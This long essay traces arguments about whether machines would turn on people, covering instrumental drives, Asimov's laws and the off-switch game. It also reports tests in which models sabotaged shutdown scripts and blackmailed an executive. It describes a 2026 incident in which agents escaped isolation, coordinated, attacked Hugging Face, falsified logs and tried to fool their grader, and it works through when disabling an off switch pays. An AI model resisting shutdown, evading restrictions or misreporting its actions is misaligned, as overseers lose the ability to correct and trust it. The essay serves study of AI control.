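Brooks's 2002 argument predicts almost exactly this. Judging by its name, the model was a small step beyond GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had begun to release earlier that month. OpenAI looked for bad behaviour, found some and held the model back despite strong competition. The episode supports Brooks's confidence in controls less strongly. OpenAI had presumably tried to make the model respect its limits, and it shelved the release because it could not rely on the model to do so.

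Earlier that year, AI companies had failed to notice what their agents were doing. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, as the Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that it had been attacked, and OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

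A defender of Brooks could say these agents were the weak, badly behaved machines he said would come first. They did limited damage and alarmed many people. Two months later, OpenAI held back a model with a related fault. So far the warnings have come well before anything like a takeover.

But Brooks also thought that people would decide which traits their machines had, and nobody decided that these agents should break into other organisations' computers. They did it during tests, which are meant to let builders find dangerous behaviour before it can hurt anyone. Brooks's argument requires people to discover a bad trait before it can do serious harm, but OpenAI took a week after the attack ended to identify its own agents as the likely source.

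## Whether machines would want to turn on their makers

Several sceptics argued that a machine could be strong, clever and unsupervised and still have no reason to harm anyone. They said that ambition, resentment and the fear of death come from evolution, so an engineered machine would have such motives only if somebody gave them to it. Brooks used a version of this argument in 2014, when he denied that deep learning gave a machine any intentions.

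If the argument is sound, it applies more broadly than the ones Pollack and Brooks made earlier. It would still hold as robots became more capable, and it does not depend on anyone noticing a dangerous trait in time, because the trait would never appear on its own.

### Motives that came from evolution

In his popular book *How the Mind Works* (1997), the psychologist Steven Pinker approached the question through Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics. Asimov's fictional robots must not harm people, must obey them and must protect their own existence, in that order of priority. Pinker admired the third law because in it Asimov recognised that self-preservation does not appear automatically in a complex system. An engineer can just as easily build a robot that lets itself fall apart, and some robots had sheared off their own limbs while their makers watched in horror. Many of the most intelligent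 machines of the time were cruise missiles and smart bombs, which are destroyed when they hit their targets.

Pinker thought the other two laws were unnecessary. A robot needs no order against doing harm if nobody orders it to do harm. The laws would make sense only if intelligence somehow led to evil, and he saw no sign that it did. Malevolence, he wrote, "does not come free with computation but has to be programmed in". A word processor, for example, will keep filling paragraphs for as long as it works.

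Pinker (2015), in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, explained why people expect intelligent machines to want power. Humans are a product of natural selection, which is competitive, so in our brains the ability to reason comes with a desire to beat rivals and gather resources. The two are still separate. Intelligence is the ability to find new ways of reaching a goal, and "being smart is not the same as wanting something." He accused the pessimists of projecting an alpha male's psychology onto machines, and said they never seemed to imagine AI developing "along female lines", good at solving problems and uninterested in domination.

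Pinker's argument directly answers Warwick, who expected machines to rule people as people rule other animals. Pinker holds that intelligence gave humans the means to dominate animals, but that humans also had to want what domination would bring.

Jeff Hawkins, founder of the company that made the PalmPilot handheld computer, reached a similar conclusion from the anatomy of the brain. In "On Intelligence" (2004), written with Sandra Blakeslee, he argued that intelligence comes from the neocortex, the brain's thin, wrinkled outer layer, which he described as a memory system that constantly predicts the next input from the senses. Fear, anger and desire come mainly from older parts of the brain, which Hawkins did not plan to copy. "Being human and being intelligent are separate matters", he wrote, in a passage quoted in a blog's *Review of "On Intelligence"* (2005). He rejected the idea that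 a machine needs emotions to function. According to *Chapter 8*, a university course outline of the book's last part, he expected that intelligent machines would not act human or deal with people in human ways. His early examples were better speech recognition and smart cars.

Bob Colwell, a former chief architect of Intel's Pentium chips, reviewed Hawkins's book for IEEE Computer in January 2005. He admired its theory of the brain but felt that it was missing a chapter, before the part on intelligent machines, on how to turn the theory into silicon. The argument about motives has a similar gap. A system that only predicts what will happen next has no basis for choosing one action over another. To make it drive a car, an engineer has to add something that ranks arriving safely above crashing. Whether the machine is dangerous depends largely on this addition, and leaving out the older parts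 of the brain does not determine what the engineer will add.

### Reading people into machines

The charge of anthropomorphism is partly an explanation of why so many people believed robots would rebel. In *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010), Joanna Bryson, an AI researcher at the University of Bath, described encountering anthropomorphism in the mid-1990s, when she worked on a humanoid robot that did not function at all. Well-educated colleagues who saw the robot, or merely heard about it, told her unprompted that it would be unethical to unplug it. In an earlier paper, she and Phil Kime had argued that excessive concern for robots and unreasonable fear of them both arise because people are unsure what makes them human, and so regard anything that senses, remembers and speaks as human too.

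She was probably right about the psychology. Warwick's suggestion that Deep Blue had let Kasparov win is a good example of the habit. But explaining why people hold a belief does not show that it is false.

People who are reassured because they expect a machine to share human decency and common sense are also projecting human traits onto it. In the same review, Colwell imagined a person guarding the door of a school gymnasium with orders to keep outsiders out and insiders in. The guard understands without being told that the real job is to protect the people inside, and would let the fire brigade through at once. A computer with the same orders would stay alert long after a bored person had fallen asleep, but if the building caught fire it would probably do the wrong thing. It would have no malice, but it would also lack the ordinary concern for people that the guard's employer took for granted.

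### Harm without hatred

The main reply to the argument that machines would have no motive to rebel came from writers who agreed with much of it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, devoted a large part of his book-length paper "Creating Friendly AI" (2001) to attacking anthropomorphism. He wrote that if you punched an AI in the nose, it would have no instinct to punch back. But he thought an AI could come to protect itself because it could not finish its work if someone destroyed it.

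In a chapter of the book "Global Catastrophic Risks" (2008), Yudkowsky made fun of people who infer what a powerful machine will do from what it could do. A superintelligence could bake enormous cheesecakes, he argued, but that doesn't mean the future will be full of them. This fits Pinker's view, but the two disagreed about whether an indifferent machine is safe. Yudkowsky wrote that a machine that neither loves nor hates you may still harm you, because "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else".

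The best-known illustration comes from a 2003 paper on the ethics of advanced AI, in which the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a superintelligent machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. Shermer (2017) quotes the result in his sceptical column *Apocalypse A.I.*, where the machine "starts transforming first all of earth" and then parts of space into paperclip factories. The goal is deliberately trivial, to show that a machine could leave no room for people without any ambition or desire for revenge.

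Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, put the argument in general form in "The Basic AI Drives" (2008). He argued, for example, that without special precautions a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. He called such tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless the designers counteract them.

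- **Staying on.** A chess robot that someone has switched off wins no games.
- **Gaining resources.** Energy, money and computing power are useful for almost any goal, including chess.
- **Keeping the goal.** If the owner plans to turn the robot into a draughts player, the new version will win no chess games either. Judged by the robot's present goal, the change is a loss.

These are instrumental goals, and they require no feeling. The distinction came up in *Pursuant to Last Post's Comment Thread about Machine Suffering…*, a blog discussion in which Alexander Kruel quoted the view that Skynet, the murderous computer in the "Terminator" films, would not fear for its life because it has no limbic system (a group of brain structures involved in emotion). Kruel agreed, but asked what the writer made of Omohundro's paper. Evolution made animals afraid of death because frightened animals survived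 more often. A machine that plans ahead could behave in much the same way by working out that it needs to be running tomorrow. Omohundro's argument applies even to a single machine with a task, whereas Warwick's "will to survive" depended on selection among many machines.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, later gave a shorter version of the argument in Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (2016). He called the idea of spontaneously evil machines "just silly", but argued that a robot whose only instruction is to fetch coffee has a strong incentive to disable its off switch, since it cannot fetch coffee if it is switched off. According to Russell, self-preservation follows from the goal and is neither innate nor put there by people. This contradicts Pinker's 1997 claim that engineers have to program it in.

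### A delivery robot and its off switch

Suppose, for example, that a delivery robot earns one point for each parcel and has 100 parcels left. There is a 20% chance that its owner will switch it off after 50 parcels. The robot can disable the switch, but it will lose 2 points in the time this takes.

| What the robot does | Expected points |
|---|---|
| Leaves the switch alone | 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 50 = 90 |
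| Disables the switch | 100 − 2 = 98 |
| Disables the switch, with a penalty of 10 for doing so | 100 − 2 − 10 = 88 |

A robot that picks the higher-scoring action will disable its off switch unless doing so carries a penalty. It has no fear of being switched off and no grudge against its owner.

This seems to support the people who thought a simple precaution would be enough. Shermer quotes the science writer Michael Chorost, who pointed out that if a machine wants things, people can punish it for behaving badly. The penalty is such a punishment, but it has to be large enough. Disabling the switch saves the robot 50 points whenever the owner would have used it, so without a penalty it is worth doing if the chance of a shutdown is above 4%. The penalty raises that threshold to 24%. If the owner becomes more suspicious and the chance rises to 30%, the robot gets 85 points for leaving the switch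 alone and 88 for disabling it, so the penalty no longer works.

Bigger jobs cause the same problem. With 1,000 parcels to deliver and a 20% chance of a shutdown halfway, the robot would average 900 points if it leaves the switch alone and 988 if it disables the switch and takes the penalty. A penalty that works for a small robot with a short round can therefore fail when the owner gives the same robot more parcels.

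The robot must also expect to be penalised. If it has an even chance of hiding what it did, the expected penalty is only 5 points, and disabling the switch in the original round yields 93.

The example assumes that the robot knows it has a switch, what the switch does and how likely the owner is to use it. It also assumes that the robot can disable the switch, chooses by comparing expected total scores for the whole round, and gives weight to nothing except the score. A Roomba met none of these conditions, but this safety disappears as machines learn more about their surroundings.

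How the owner defines the score matters just as much. The robot in the table earns points only for parcels it delivers itself. If it instead earned a point for every parcel that reached its address, whoever carried it, and a second robot would finish the round after a shutdown, leaving the switch alone would be worth the full 100 points, while disabling it would still be worth 98. With this goal, the robot would have no reason to resist. Omohundro's drives are therefore less universal than his examples suggest, though an owner would have to plan for this and have a second robot ready.

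Russell proposed a more general remedy. The machine's purpose should be to satisfy human values, but it should be uncertain what those values are and learn about them by watching what people do. The robot can then learn from an owner reaching for the switch. Suppose the owner does this only when something has gone wrong, such as the robot leaving parcels at the wrong houses, so that the remaining 50 deliveries would do 30 points' worth of harm. Leaving the switch alone is still worth 90 points, while disabling it is worth 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × (50 − 30) − 2, or 82, so the robot now leaves the switch alone without any penalty.

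The remedy depends on how far the robot trusts its owner's judgement. In this example, if the robot thinks that more than half of all shutdowns are mistakes, it again does better by disabling the switch. Russell accepted that people are irrational, inconsistent and weak-willed, and that a machine that learns from them would have to allow for this. But a robot that allows too much for human error has a reason to overrule the people who are trying to correct it.

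### Would an intelligent machine be so single-minded?

In 2019 Pinker considered the newer argument, which did not depend on a machine wanting power, since Bostrom's machine wanted only paperclips. In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, he called such scenarios "self-refuting". They require people brilliant enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to give it control of the universe without testing it. They also require a machine that can rewire brains but makes elementary mistakes about what its instructions mean. In his view, the ability to weigh conflicting goals "is intelligence", as is the ability to understand what a speaker intends, so neither is an extra feature that engineers might forget to install. He described a machine that pursued one goal and ignored all others as "artificially stupid", in a passage that ArtsJournal's *Afraid The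 Robots Will Take Over?* quotes.

Pinker's point about testing is the same as Brooks's, and its strength depends on how good the tests are. His point about understanding is weaker because it conflicts with his own distinction between being smart and wanting something. If intelligence does not bring a desire for power, it does not bring a desire to be helpful either. A machine could fully understand that its makers did not want to become paperclips and still have no goal that made their wishes matter, just as a con artist can understand a victim's intentions and still act against them.

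His objection defeats some of the cruder stories, in which a machine floods a town because it did not realise that its owners wanted the people to survive. Engineers could use a machine's understanding of language to give it a better goal than making as many paperclips as possible, but they would still have to make it act on what it understood.

Another objection is that real machines do not maximise a fixed score. Brooks's early robots had layers of behaviour and no overall score to increase. Even a neural network that developers train with rewards does not necessarily calculate those rewards when it acts. Training makes some kinds of behaviour more likely and produces a mixture of habits, some of which may conflict. We might learn little about such a machine from a proof about an ideal maximiser.

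Omohundro anticipated this objection and argued that a machine able to modify itself would tend to become more like the ideal, because inconsistent preferences waste resources. A machine that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A could pay to swap B for A, A for C and C for B, and end up where it started with less money. It would therefore have a reason to correct the inconsistency. This reply is plausible for a machine that already cares about its long-term results and can rewrite its own preferences. It is much less convincing for a machine that lacks both traits, and people have long functioned despite inconsistent preferences.

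Even a machine that is not a perfect maximiser may resist being shut down if it plans well enough to see that a shutdown would stop it finishing its task, and has no stronger tendency to accept the shutdown. Developers have a reason to build the planning ability, because customers pay for machines that finish tasks. The tendency to accept shutdown has to come from deliberate effort.

The 2016 blog post *It's not Intelligence* and the replies to it show how people's intuitions about this divided. The blogger separated computing speed, inventiveness and agency, and argued that a takeover requires "desires, plans, and intentions", on which AI was "still at zero". One reader replied that useful work also requires desires, or something close to them. An AI driver, for example, has to value the lives of pedestrians or at least act as if it does. Another pointed out that a machine's makers choose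 its goals but the machine may choose its own sub-goals. The blogger answered that computers could only imitate agency, but that distinction would matter little to a pedestrian in the car's path.

### Who chooses the goals?

Bryson thought it was a mistake to discuss what robots might want as though nobody were responsible for it. By "slaves" in her title, she meant servants that people own, and she argued that robots could be servants without being persons. She pointed out that people design, make and operate robots, and "determine their goals and desires". A robot can be frustrated only if someone gives it a goal it cannot reach, and it will mind only if someone programs it to find frustration distressing. She concluded that builders have a duty to make robots that their owners owe nothing to. Brooks had expected people to build some robots that deserved rights, which Bryson wanted them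 to avoid.

Her main concern was that people would use robots to escape blame. She saw no more reason to treat an autonomous gun as a moral agent than to treat a dishwasher as one. If a robot does harm, the fault lies with whoever operated it or built it badly. That conclusion is sound even if Omohundro is right. The owner of the delivery robot sent out a machine that could disable the switch and had a reason to, even though the owner didn't tell it to.

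Bryson's point only partly supports the claim that robots will not turn on people, because choosing a machine's goal does not mean choosing everything it will do to reach that goal. Bryson acknowledged that people sometimes determine a robot's behaviour only indirectly, by specifying its intelligence or how it acquires that intelligence. The more indirect the method, the less the builders know about what they have chosen.

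She also proposed continuously copying a robot's memory to another site and mass-producing its body, so that nobody would hesitate between saving a person and saving a robot from a fire. This would also help with the off switch. If a replacement could carry on the same work, shutting a robot down would barely set back its goal, as in the version of the example with a second robot.

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, started from nearly the same premise but was much more worried. In *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines* (2005), he wrote that people must accept the competitive motives they evolved with but can design the motives of machines. He concluded that a broad political movement should regulate those motives. He feared that intelligent machines would end the rough equality of intelligence on which the trend towards social equality depended.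 Whoever designs a machine's motives may be careless or may want it to serve a few people at everyone else's expense.

### Tests on language models

In the 2000s nobody could test these arguments, because no machine understood that it could be switched off. By 2025 language models could read about their own shutdown and take steps to prevent it.

That summer Palisade Research, an American non-profit organisation, published an experiment in which a model worked through easy mathematics problems on a computer. Partway through, a message told the model that the computer would shut down if the model asked for the next problem. The model could accept this or alter the shutdown program and carry on. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When the instructions also told it to allow itself to be shut down, it still sabotaged the shutdown in 7 of 100.

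Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, researchers at Google DeepMind, suspected that the model was confused about its instructions. Palisade had told it to finish the problems and also to allow the shutdown, but not which mattered more. When they stated plainly that the shutdown took priority, o3 complied every time. Palisade replied with a larger study in September 2025. Clearer instructions reduced the sabotage in most models but did not eliminate it in all of them, and under some conditions a model interfered in up to 97% of runs.

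The confusion that Rajamanoharan and Nanda found is good reason to doubt that o3 valued its own survival. It is a weaker reply to Omohundro, who never claimed that a machine would value survival for its own sake. A model that disables a shutdown program because it thinks it should finish its mathematics is doing roughly what he predicted. The experiment also supports Bryson, since a sentence from the people in charge was enough to change what o3 did.

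In "Agentic Misalignment" (June 2025), Anthropic had 16 models from several companies each play an email assistant at an invented firm. In one scenario, the model read that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed him in 96% of runs, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 did so in 79%. When the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict between the model's goal and the firm's plans, blackmail almost disappeared.

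Anthropic's researchers had written the story so that blackmail was the obvious move, and they said they knew of no such case in real use. A model trained on thousands of thrillers might simply continue the plot. But that may not be the whole explanation, because Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in under 7% of those in which it stated that the situation was a test. This evidence is suggestive at best, since what a model writes about its beliefs may not be accurate. The difference also makes later tests harder to interpret. Anthropic reported much better behaviour from Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September, but that model sometimes wrote that it seemed to be in a test.

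The rates therefore measure how models behave in particular staged situations, and small changes of wording can alter them greatly. They do not estimate how often a model would resist its owners in ordinary work. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 did damage outside a staged situation, but it is better evidence that agents will overstep limits to complete a task than that they will protect themselves.

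The experiments also show a weakness in the argument that machines would have no motive to rebel. Pinker and Hawkins assumed that a machine would lack human drives because it had not gone through human evolution. Language models have not gone through it either, but they learned to write by predicting enormous quantities of text by people who had. That text is full of ambition, revenge and fear of death, as well as kindness and self-sacrifice. Developers then train the models further to be helpful, which works well in most conversations. But a model can produce a threat that nobody programmed into it, because it has learned from the text how and when people make threats.

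## Whether machines would act together, and whether people could stop them

An organised uprising requires many machines to act together and people to fail to stop them. If a machine has a reason to resist its owners, it may be the only one that does, and its owners may still be able to switch it off.

### What machines would need in order to combine

To act together against people, machines would need compatible aims, a way to communicate and some reason to trust one another. The argument from instrumental goals implies that a single machine would have a reason to resist, but also that machines are less likely to have compatible aims. A chess robot and a delivery robot might both gain by escaping their owners' control, but if each seeks as much electricity and computing power as it can get, they are also rivals. They could form an alliance, as rival states do against a common enemy, but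 a robot that expected the other to betray it might do better by staying obedient.

In the 2000s there were simpler reasons to find such an alliance far-fetched. Different companies built robots for different jobs and wrote narrow programs for them. A Roomba's program dealt only with cleaning floors, so it could not have acted on a proposal to revolt. Robots also had no common language, and Gates complained that code from one machine seldom worked in another. A robot in Reading did teach one in Buffalo over the internet, but both belonged to the same family of machines.

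Identical copies could get around these obstacles. If a company sells a million copies of a robot, they all run the same program, so they can read one another's signals. A copy that can reason about other machines can predict what the rest will do by working out what it would do in their place, so it has much less need to trust them.

Copies of the same robot do not automatically share a goal. If each of a thousand delivery robots is scored only on its own deliveries, they will compete for parcels. They share a goal only if each is scored on the deliveries made by all of them.

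Machines would not need to cooperate if one computer controlled many bodies. Roger Clarke, a computer scientist at the Australian National University, foresaw this possibility as computers, networks and robots merged. His paper *Asimov's Laws of Robotics* (1993) distinguished a central intelligence with sensors and limbs in many places from a group of separate robots coordinated in some way. People trying to stop a central intelligence would have one obvious target.

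### Four researchers in the summer of 2004

The film "I, Robot" has a central computer of this kind. It is set in 2035, when robots make up a fifth of the population and people trust them because engineers have built Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics into them. The computer reinterprets the laws and decides that the best way to protect people is to rule them.

To mark the film's release in July 2004, Popular Science's *Could Robots Take Over the World?* described the problem behind the plot. A robot has to make its own decisions to be really useful, but one that can do this can also disobey. The four researchers the magazine quoted disagreed about how serious the problem was and what to do about it.

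Clarke doubted that rules would be enough, because a robot has to apply them to data. He thought engineers might assemble the data a robot needs to climb stairs, but that it would be far harder to assemble the data it needs to deal with people. The film's director, Alex Proyas, said that robots that functioned like humans would need much more sophisticated rules than Asimov's three.

Tom Mitchell, a machine-learning expert at Carnegie Mellon, imagined "sanity checks", in which a robot would run each command through a very complex set of laws before carrying it out. The laws could override a command that conflicted with them or resulted from a malfunction, and people could update the laws as often as necessary.

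Stuart Russell considered every solution proposed so far completely inadequate. He asked what would stop intelligent robots from "getting together and rewiring themselves" so that the safeguards no longer worked.

Rosalind Picard, of the MIT Media Lab, saw no reason for fear any time soon. "We can't even build a machine as smart as a dog," she said, adding that "we can always just pull the plug."

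Picard and Russell could both have been right, since she was talking about the machines of 2004 and he was talking about intelligent machines that did not yet exist. Her remark about the dog is another version of the argument that robots were incapable of an uprising. Her remark about the plug is a broader claim, because "always" includes machines much cleverer than dogs. But a dog can learn to hide when its owner runs a bath, so even a machine as clever as a dog might be harder to unplug than the robots she had in mind.

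Russell did not explain why robots would want to get together, or show that they would. But his question does point to an assumption behind the safeguards, that each robot would face them without help from other robots.

### Asimov's laws

Asimov began writing robot stories in 1940 because he was tired of plots in which robots destroyed their creator. He and the editor John W. Campbell drew up the three laws that Pinker discussed, which put not harming people first, obedience second and self-preservation last. The First Law also forbids a robot from doing nothing while a human comes to harm.

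In the stories, engineers build the laws into the circuits of the robot's brain, so it physically cannot break them. Clarke treated the stories as a thought experiment about whether such rules could control real machines, and found that following them requires a great deal of understanding.

To follow the First Law, a robot has to know what a human is. If its designers defined humans by skin colour, height or accent, it could obey the law and still kill anyone who did not fit the definition. It also has to know what counts as harm. In one story, a mind-reading robot tells people what they want to hear because the truth would hurt their feelings. A robot often has to choose between harms, as in Asimov's first robot story, where Robbie knocks the breath out of a girl while snatching her from the path of a tractor. Orders can also conflict, and Asimov asked whether a robot must obey a child,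 a criminal or a decent person who does not understand what the order will lead to.

A robot that followed Asimov's laws could still refuse to be switched off if it was convinced that people needed it. Self-preservation comes last in the laws, so a robot must apparently let people dismantle it if they order it to. But Clarke noted that in several stories a robot need not obey an order to destroy itself if obeying would harm a human. The rule against letting humans come to harm through inaction might even oblige a robot to take charge of people who endanger themselves, as the computer in "I, Robot" does when it takes the duty to protect people too far.

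In *Beyond Asimov*, Murphy and Woods (2009) also read the stories as a test of how people and robots cope when things go wrong. One lesson they drew was that nobody can guarantee that a robot will always take the correct action in time.

Better programming could reduce some of these problems, and a modern language model can interpret the word "harm" much better than any robot of 2004 could. But builders also have to want their robots to follow Asimov's laws. An army that buys armed robots wants them to injure people, so the robots best equipped for an uprising would be the least likely to be programmed with the First Law.

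### Checks on commands

With Mitchell's sanity checks, the rules do not have to be perfect at the start, because engineers can add a rule against anything foolish a robot does. This applies Brooks's method of gradual correction to the rules, and like his method, it comes too late if the first mistake is a disaster.

The checks also depend on a harmful plan containing a harmful command. Suppose a household robot moves a chair to the window, opens the window to air the room and then leaves to answer the door. Each command is harmless, but with a toddler in the room, the result could be fatal. A checker that examined the whole plan could catch this, but it would have to predict consequences about as well as the robot that made the plan. People would then have to trust the checker too. If it were a copy of the robot's own program, it might well miss the same dangers.

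Finally, the robot must be unable to alter the checker. Engineers could run the checker on a separate computer that the robot can't reach, but two robots might each be able to reach the other's checker. Russell's question about robots getting together is strongest here, because cooperation could defeat a safeguard that would work against each robot alone.

### The off switch

An off switch can work even if the robot understands nothing and its makers have not foreseen what will go wrong. In a 1951 radio lecture, the mathematician Alan Turing suggested that people might keep intelligent machines in their place by "turning off the power at strategic moments". He thought people should feel greatly humbled as a species even if they could do this.

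An off switch works only if someone notices the trouble in time, has the authority to act and can do without the machine's work. It also has to reach every copy. DARPA's desert races met these requirements, with staff following each vehicle and carrying a wireless stop control. Warwick argued that a bank or an army that relied on its machines might hesitate to switch them off.

Switching a machine off also works only if people reach the switch before the machine disables it. In a 2016 Scientific American article, Russell complained that people who propose to "switch them off" talk as though a superintelligent machine would be too stupid to anticipate this. He did not expect a firewall to contain such a machine either, since nobody had invented one that was secure against ordinary humans.

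### A robot that gains by waiting

Russell also helped to put his own remedy, a robot that is unsure what people value, into mathematical form. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, analysed a game between one robot and one person. The robot is considering an action that has some value, U, to the person. U may be positive or negative. The person knows it, but the robot does not. The robot wants only what is best for the person, and it has three options:

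- It can act at once, without giving the person a chance to intervene. The result is worth U.
- It can switch itself off. The result is worth 0.
- It can announce the action and wait. The person then either lets it go ahead, which is worth U, or presses the switch, which is worth 0.

A person who always chooses correctly will allow the action when U is positive and stop it when U is negative, so a robot that waits always gets the better of U and 0. It never does worse by waiting, and it expects to do better if it thinks U could be either positive or negative.

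Suppose the robot thinks its action has an 80% chance of doing 10 points of good and a 20% chance of doing 20 points of harm. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20, or 4 points on average. If it waits, the person will stop the action if it is harmful, so waiting is worth 0.8 × 10, or 8 points on average.

The advantage shrinks if the person makes mistakes. The last column of the table is for a person who makes the wrong choice 10% of the time, whatever is at stake.

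| What the robot believes | Acts at once | Waits for a person who never errs | Waits for a person who errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of +10, 20% chance of −20 | 4 | 8 | 6.8 |
| 98% chance of +10, 2% chance of −20 | 9.4 | 9.8 | 8.8 |
| Certain of +10 | 10 | 10 | 9 |

The robot in the top row should wait unless the person errs more than a third of the time. The one in the middle row should act at once if the person errs more than about 4% of the time. A robot that is certain has nothing to learn from the person, so any chance that the person will make a mistake gives it a reason to bypass the switch.

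Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a more realistic person, who makes more mistakes when little is at stake. If the robot's belief about U follows a bell curve, its gain from waiting, compared with its best alternative, is

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(C)

μ is the robot's average estimate of U, and σ² is the variance of its belief about U, which measures how unsure it is. π(U) is the probability that the person lets the action go ahead, so E[π′(U)] is the average rate at which approval rises as the action becomes more valuable. Pr(C) is the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The robot has more reason to wait when it is less sure of U and when the person's choices more closely follow their own interests.

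A random power cut does not depend on anyone's interests, so E[π′(U)] is zero and the formula leaves only a loss. The delivery robot in the previous section at first treated its owner's switch as the same kind of random risk, so it had a reason to disable the switch.

### Where the result stops

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues did not think a robot should always defer to people. A driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, for example, should not give the child an off switch. But a machine far more capable than its owners might come to see them as we see the toddler, as unfit to control the off switch, and the worry about superintelligence is about such machines.

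Designers can't solve this by making the robot as unsure as possible, because a robot with no idea what people want cannot choose anything useful to propose. In the simulations, the robot was most valuable when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Adding more uncertainty reduced its value, more so when it had more actions to choose from.

The robot's starting beliefs also have to be right. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) describes a robot whose programmers gave it mistaken beliefs about what people value. In 5% of cases it ignores an instruction to shut down and does 50 points of damage, an average loss of 2.5 points. Since the robot can never gain more than 2 points, people would do better not to switch it on.

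A robot may also know things that the person does not. According to *The Oversight Game* (2025), *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber and colleagues, 2024) showed that private information can lead a robot to resist shutdown even when it shares the person's goals. The robot may have reason to think that the person would not press the switch if they knew what it knows.

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that, when people are not perfectly rational, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain. But uncertainty does not guarantee that it will.

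Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged another limit of their game, which is that the person is the robot's only source of information about the goal. If there were another source, the robot might disable its switch, consult that source and then decide for itself. Other robots could be such a source, so the limit matters for an uprising. The game therefore does not settle Russell's question of 2004, although it gives a good reason to build machines that are unsure of their goals. The result also applies to a design that the language models of the 2020s do not follow.

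### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026 hundreds of software agents worked together to get around safeguards. OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software on a set of exercises called ExploitGym. It launched tens of thousands of agents, intending to keep them isolated from one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to leave one another messages and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, in which agents broke into the company's computers and obtained some private data.

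Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. They had about 1,300 transcripts, which included the reasoning the agents wrote as they worked. The transcripts were so long that the investigators left much of the reading to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable.

They concluded that the agents mainly wanted to understand the program that would mark their work. Many had exercises that were accidentally impossible to solve as intended. Agents had found another way to produce the secret text that served as proof of success, but they believed the marking program would also check how they had obtained it and hoped to find clues at Hugging Face.

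An AI classifier examined 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 were interested in the marking program, 89 were interested in solutions or earlier attempts, and 21 wanted to help other agents. METR did not have time to check these classifications closely. The agents were also wrong about the marking. OpenAI's version did not check how they got the answer, so they could have passed without attacking anyone.

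### How the agents cooperated

The old reasons for thinking that machines could not act together did not apply to these agents. Most of the agents in the attack were copies of one unreleased OpenAI model, and the rest ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. They wrote to one another in abbreviated English. The agents with impossible exercises could all benefit from the same trick.

Agents given the same exercise called one another "exact duplicates" and formed teams. One agent that had little of its computing budget left passed its notes to a duplicate that had more, and the duplicate then directed the work of hundreds of others. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing to run an experiment for the rest. They behaved like the delivery robots whose goal is for every parcel to arrive, whichever robot carries it.

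The cooperation was far from perfect. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents that blocked one another's work and ignored requests to pause. A few agents refused to take part because they considered the attack unethical. One agent hesitated because its instructions did not cover a real company's computers, but went ahead after a second agent wrote "GO" and gave it a six-minute deadline. It accepted permission from another machine, whereas the off-switch game assumes that permission comes from a person.

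The incident bears most directly on coordination, the fourth of the five conditions for an uprising. It shows that copies of a model can organise themselves in large numbers even when their makers intended to keep them apart. It also bears on autonomy, since no human directed the attack.

The agents were trying to pass a test that their makers had set, so this was not an uprising. They opposed OpenAI in a narrow sense, by escaping its restrictions and trying to fool its marking program, but METR found no campaign against people. The agents often reasoned about evading automatic security systems, but only rarely and weakly about evading humans. They also do not seem to have prioritised survival, since some knowingly risked ending their own runs.

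### How the safeguards did

Rules did little to restrain the agents, which often wrote that the attack was outside their task and then continued it. They understood the limit well enough, unlike Asimov's robots, which have trouble working out what a rule means.

Monitoring might have given staff time to stop the agents. OpenAI had programs that checked its models' written reasoning but did not run them on these tests. It estimated that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. However, OpenAI was judging its own system and already knew what kind of behaviour to look for. METR also found that agents had falsified parts of the record of their actions in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. These were small trials, but a checker that relied on such records could miss a larger deception.

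People were still able to stop the agents. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July, and OpenAI began stopping the tests on 19 July. OpenAI had a chance to stop them earlier, on 27 June, when a monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual activity two weeks before the main attack. In its technical report, OpenAI says that staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym test whose agents were using an improvised message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.

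## How widely each view was held, and who spoke for the field

In the 2000s, people who dismissed the idea of a robot uprising sometimes said most researchers agreed with them. They may have been right, but nobody at the time surveyed a representative group of researchers about this.

### A letter about the Christmas Lectures

In December 2000 Kevin Warwick was about to give the Royal Institution Christmas Lectures, an annual televised series for young people. The committee of Britain's largest and oldest AI society objected in the same Times Higher Education letter that mocked Warwick's first implant. Colton, who wrote the letter on the committee's behalf, accepted that Warwick would probably not tell the children that robots would enslave them by their fifties, but the committee worried that the lectures would make him look like a spokesman for AI.

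Colton grouped Warwick with Roger Penrose, who held that computers would never be intelligent. He called both men "computologers", people who use computer science to predict the future as astrologers use astronomy. He wrote that most AI researchers did not share such predictions.

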